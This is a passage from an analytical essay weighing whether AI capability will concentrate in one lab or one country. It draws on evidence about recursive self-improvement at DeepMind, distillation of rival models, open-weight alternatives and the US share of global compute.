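This loop could make a short lag much more serious. If a new generation of models takes a year, a lab six months behind is half a generation behind and stays there. But suppose each generation halves the time needed for the next, from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The leader completes its fourth generation after 22.5 months, when a rival following the same path six months later is only three-quarters of the way through its second. The lag is still six months, but the gap has grown from half a generation to more than two. The halving couldn't continue for long,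 because chips take time to make and experiments take time to run, but three or four rounds would be enough to leave rivals far behind.

Automating part of the research would have a much smaller effect. According to Xataka, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent made an important component of Gemini 23% faster in 2025. If that component took up 5% of training time, training would finish only about 1% sooner.

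### What Google has measured

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved.

The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that engineers handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and the rest still needed human work. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. Argon solved only about half the tasks in one of the company's internal tests.

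If every code change took the same effort and the agents' changes took engineers no time, handing 12% of changes to agents would make the engineers about 14% faster. The real gain in coding is probably larger, because AI also helps with the other 88%. But coding is only part of research, and a team that codes faster may wait longer for chips to run its experiments.

DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress on an index built from 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, and we can't tell from a few months of data whether progress has really sped up by 30% or not at all. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute. That explanation supports the second premise more than the third. The assessment also relied on a survey of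 only 12 senior staff, who may not notice a gradual change in their own pace.

At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Xataka adds that he did not explain how DeepMind uses it, and that he also gave much of the credit to investments made six or seven months earlier.

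Both statements could be true. DeepMind's published figures end in September, and it released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. AI could also have become essential to the work without speeding it up overall, if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Still, the October report is better evidence because it contains measurements. Kavukcuoglu was speaking when investors wanted to know what Alphabet's spending would achieve. DeepMind, on the other hand, may have had an incentive to understate acceleration in a safety report, because signs of it would have pointed to a higher risk.

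Google's other leaders disagree about how far the process has gone. Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Later that month its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The same article describes a report by Gladstone AI in which most of the researchers interviewed, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected RSI to emerge within 3 to 12 months. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a lab can begin RSI long before people stop taking part in it.

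The Institute for Progress finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says much less is known about how much such automation would speed up improvements in AI's capabilities. It seems right to separate the two questions, because the share of code that AI writes is easy to count but a poor measure of how soon the next model will arrive.

People may also choose to slow the loop down. Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). A lab that checks each step carefully could fall behind one that doesn't.

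For now, several labs seem to be entering the loop together. According to Xataka, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, a share similar to DeepMind's. If every lab speeds up equally and at the same time, none gains on the others. The third premise holds only if one lab starts earlier or has a model that is noticeably better at research.

### Can rivals copy the leader, or do without it?

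In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, an open model was very close to the front. In October Artificial Analysis changed the index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny reports that Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models had not changed.

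Developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen, so secret tasks are probably a better guide to how it will perform on unfamiliar work. But any choice of tasks favours some models, and the newspaper notes that the new tasks suit expensive American systems. The usual estimate of a six-month lag may therefore be about right for routine work but too short for the hardest work.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. Cost would not have been much of an obstacle, since all 16 million exchanges would have cost $800,000 if they averaged 2,000 output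 tokens at $25 per million tokens.

Taboga gives two reasons why this kind of copying has limits. First, a model trained to imitate a stronger one learns what that model does when things go well, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong in about 5% of 10-step tasks and 63% of 200-step tasks. A lab can teach recovery through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and earns rewards for success. Second, labs hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

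Neither limit rules out distillation as a shortcut. A rival can start with copied answers and then use reinforcement learning to make the model reliable on long tasks. This second stage takes a lot of compute, so export controls on chips make distillation less useful even if they do nothing to prevent it.

The leader can protect itself better by keeping its best model private, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. Google gave Argon only to selected users at first, then opened it to everyone about two weeks later. Labs may also use a model internally well before any customer sees it. If a lab uses a model internally for three months, and rivals need six months after its release to match it, the lab's true lead is nine months.

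But the revenue loop depends on sales, so the third and fourth premises are in tension. A lab can keep rivals from studying its best model only by not selling it, which means giving up money for compute. Withholding the model for long makes sense only if it is worth more in the lab's own research than on the market, and if the lab has other funding in the meantime. Google could do this more easily than a lab that depends on subscriptions.

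Many customers can do without the leader. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the Neon model ranked third on the new index in November, just behind larger and slower models. A company that lost access to the top-ranked American model could move to another that is nearly as good. If it lost access to every American model, it could still use a Chinese open-weight model, as some American start-ups already do to save money.

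Serving a downloaded model still takes chips. Taboga reports that Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because it could not serve everyone. Most users therefore rent open-weight models from a company that runs them, and the large American cloud providers all offer some. A business in Brazil that uses a Chinese model through Amazon does not depend on OpenAI, but the US government could still order Amazon to cut off its access.

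### What follows if the premises hold only in part

To become the only hub, a single company would probably need a research loop strong enough to turn a lead of a few months into a lead of generations, and it would have to keep rivals away from its models while this happened. If each of the four premises had an even chance of being true of one company, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. That figure would be too low, because the premises are linked. A lab with a much faster research programme could attract most of the world's compute and stay ahead of anyone trying to copy it, so the third premise, if true, might make the first and fourth true as well.

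Even then, others could stop the company from growing. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the cloud companies they rent computing power from, and Google depends on the foreign factories that make its chips. The US government could also step in before any company became powerful enough to ignore it.

Much less has to be true for the hub to be a single country. It is enough that labs need a great deal of compute to compete at the frontier, and that copying takes months and works poorly on the hardest tasks. The United States, with 72% of the compute, will then have most of the leading labs, whichever lab is ahead in a given month. The evidence from 2026 best supports this conclusion. But the hub is a coalition rather than a country to the extent that the United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories.

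Several hubs would emerge if rivals could stay close to the frontier with much less compute, or if China learned to make enough of its own chips. For everyday uses, this has already happened to some degree. A ban on American models would barely affect a hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on a few of its own chips, but losing American chips would seriously harm a frontier lab that relies on them.

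The same technology can therefore have several hubs for routine work and one for the most demanding. How much work falls into each group depends on how much models improve in six months. While progress is steady, a hospital can accept a model that is six months old. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a model that old could be two generations behind, and one that was good enough for the hospital might no longer be good enough for a drug company or army whose rival has the latest one.
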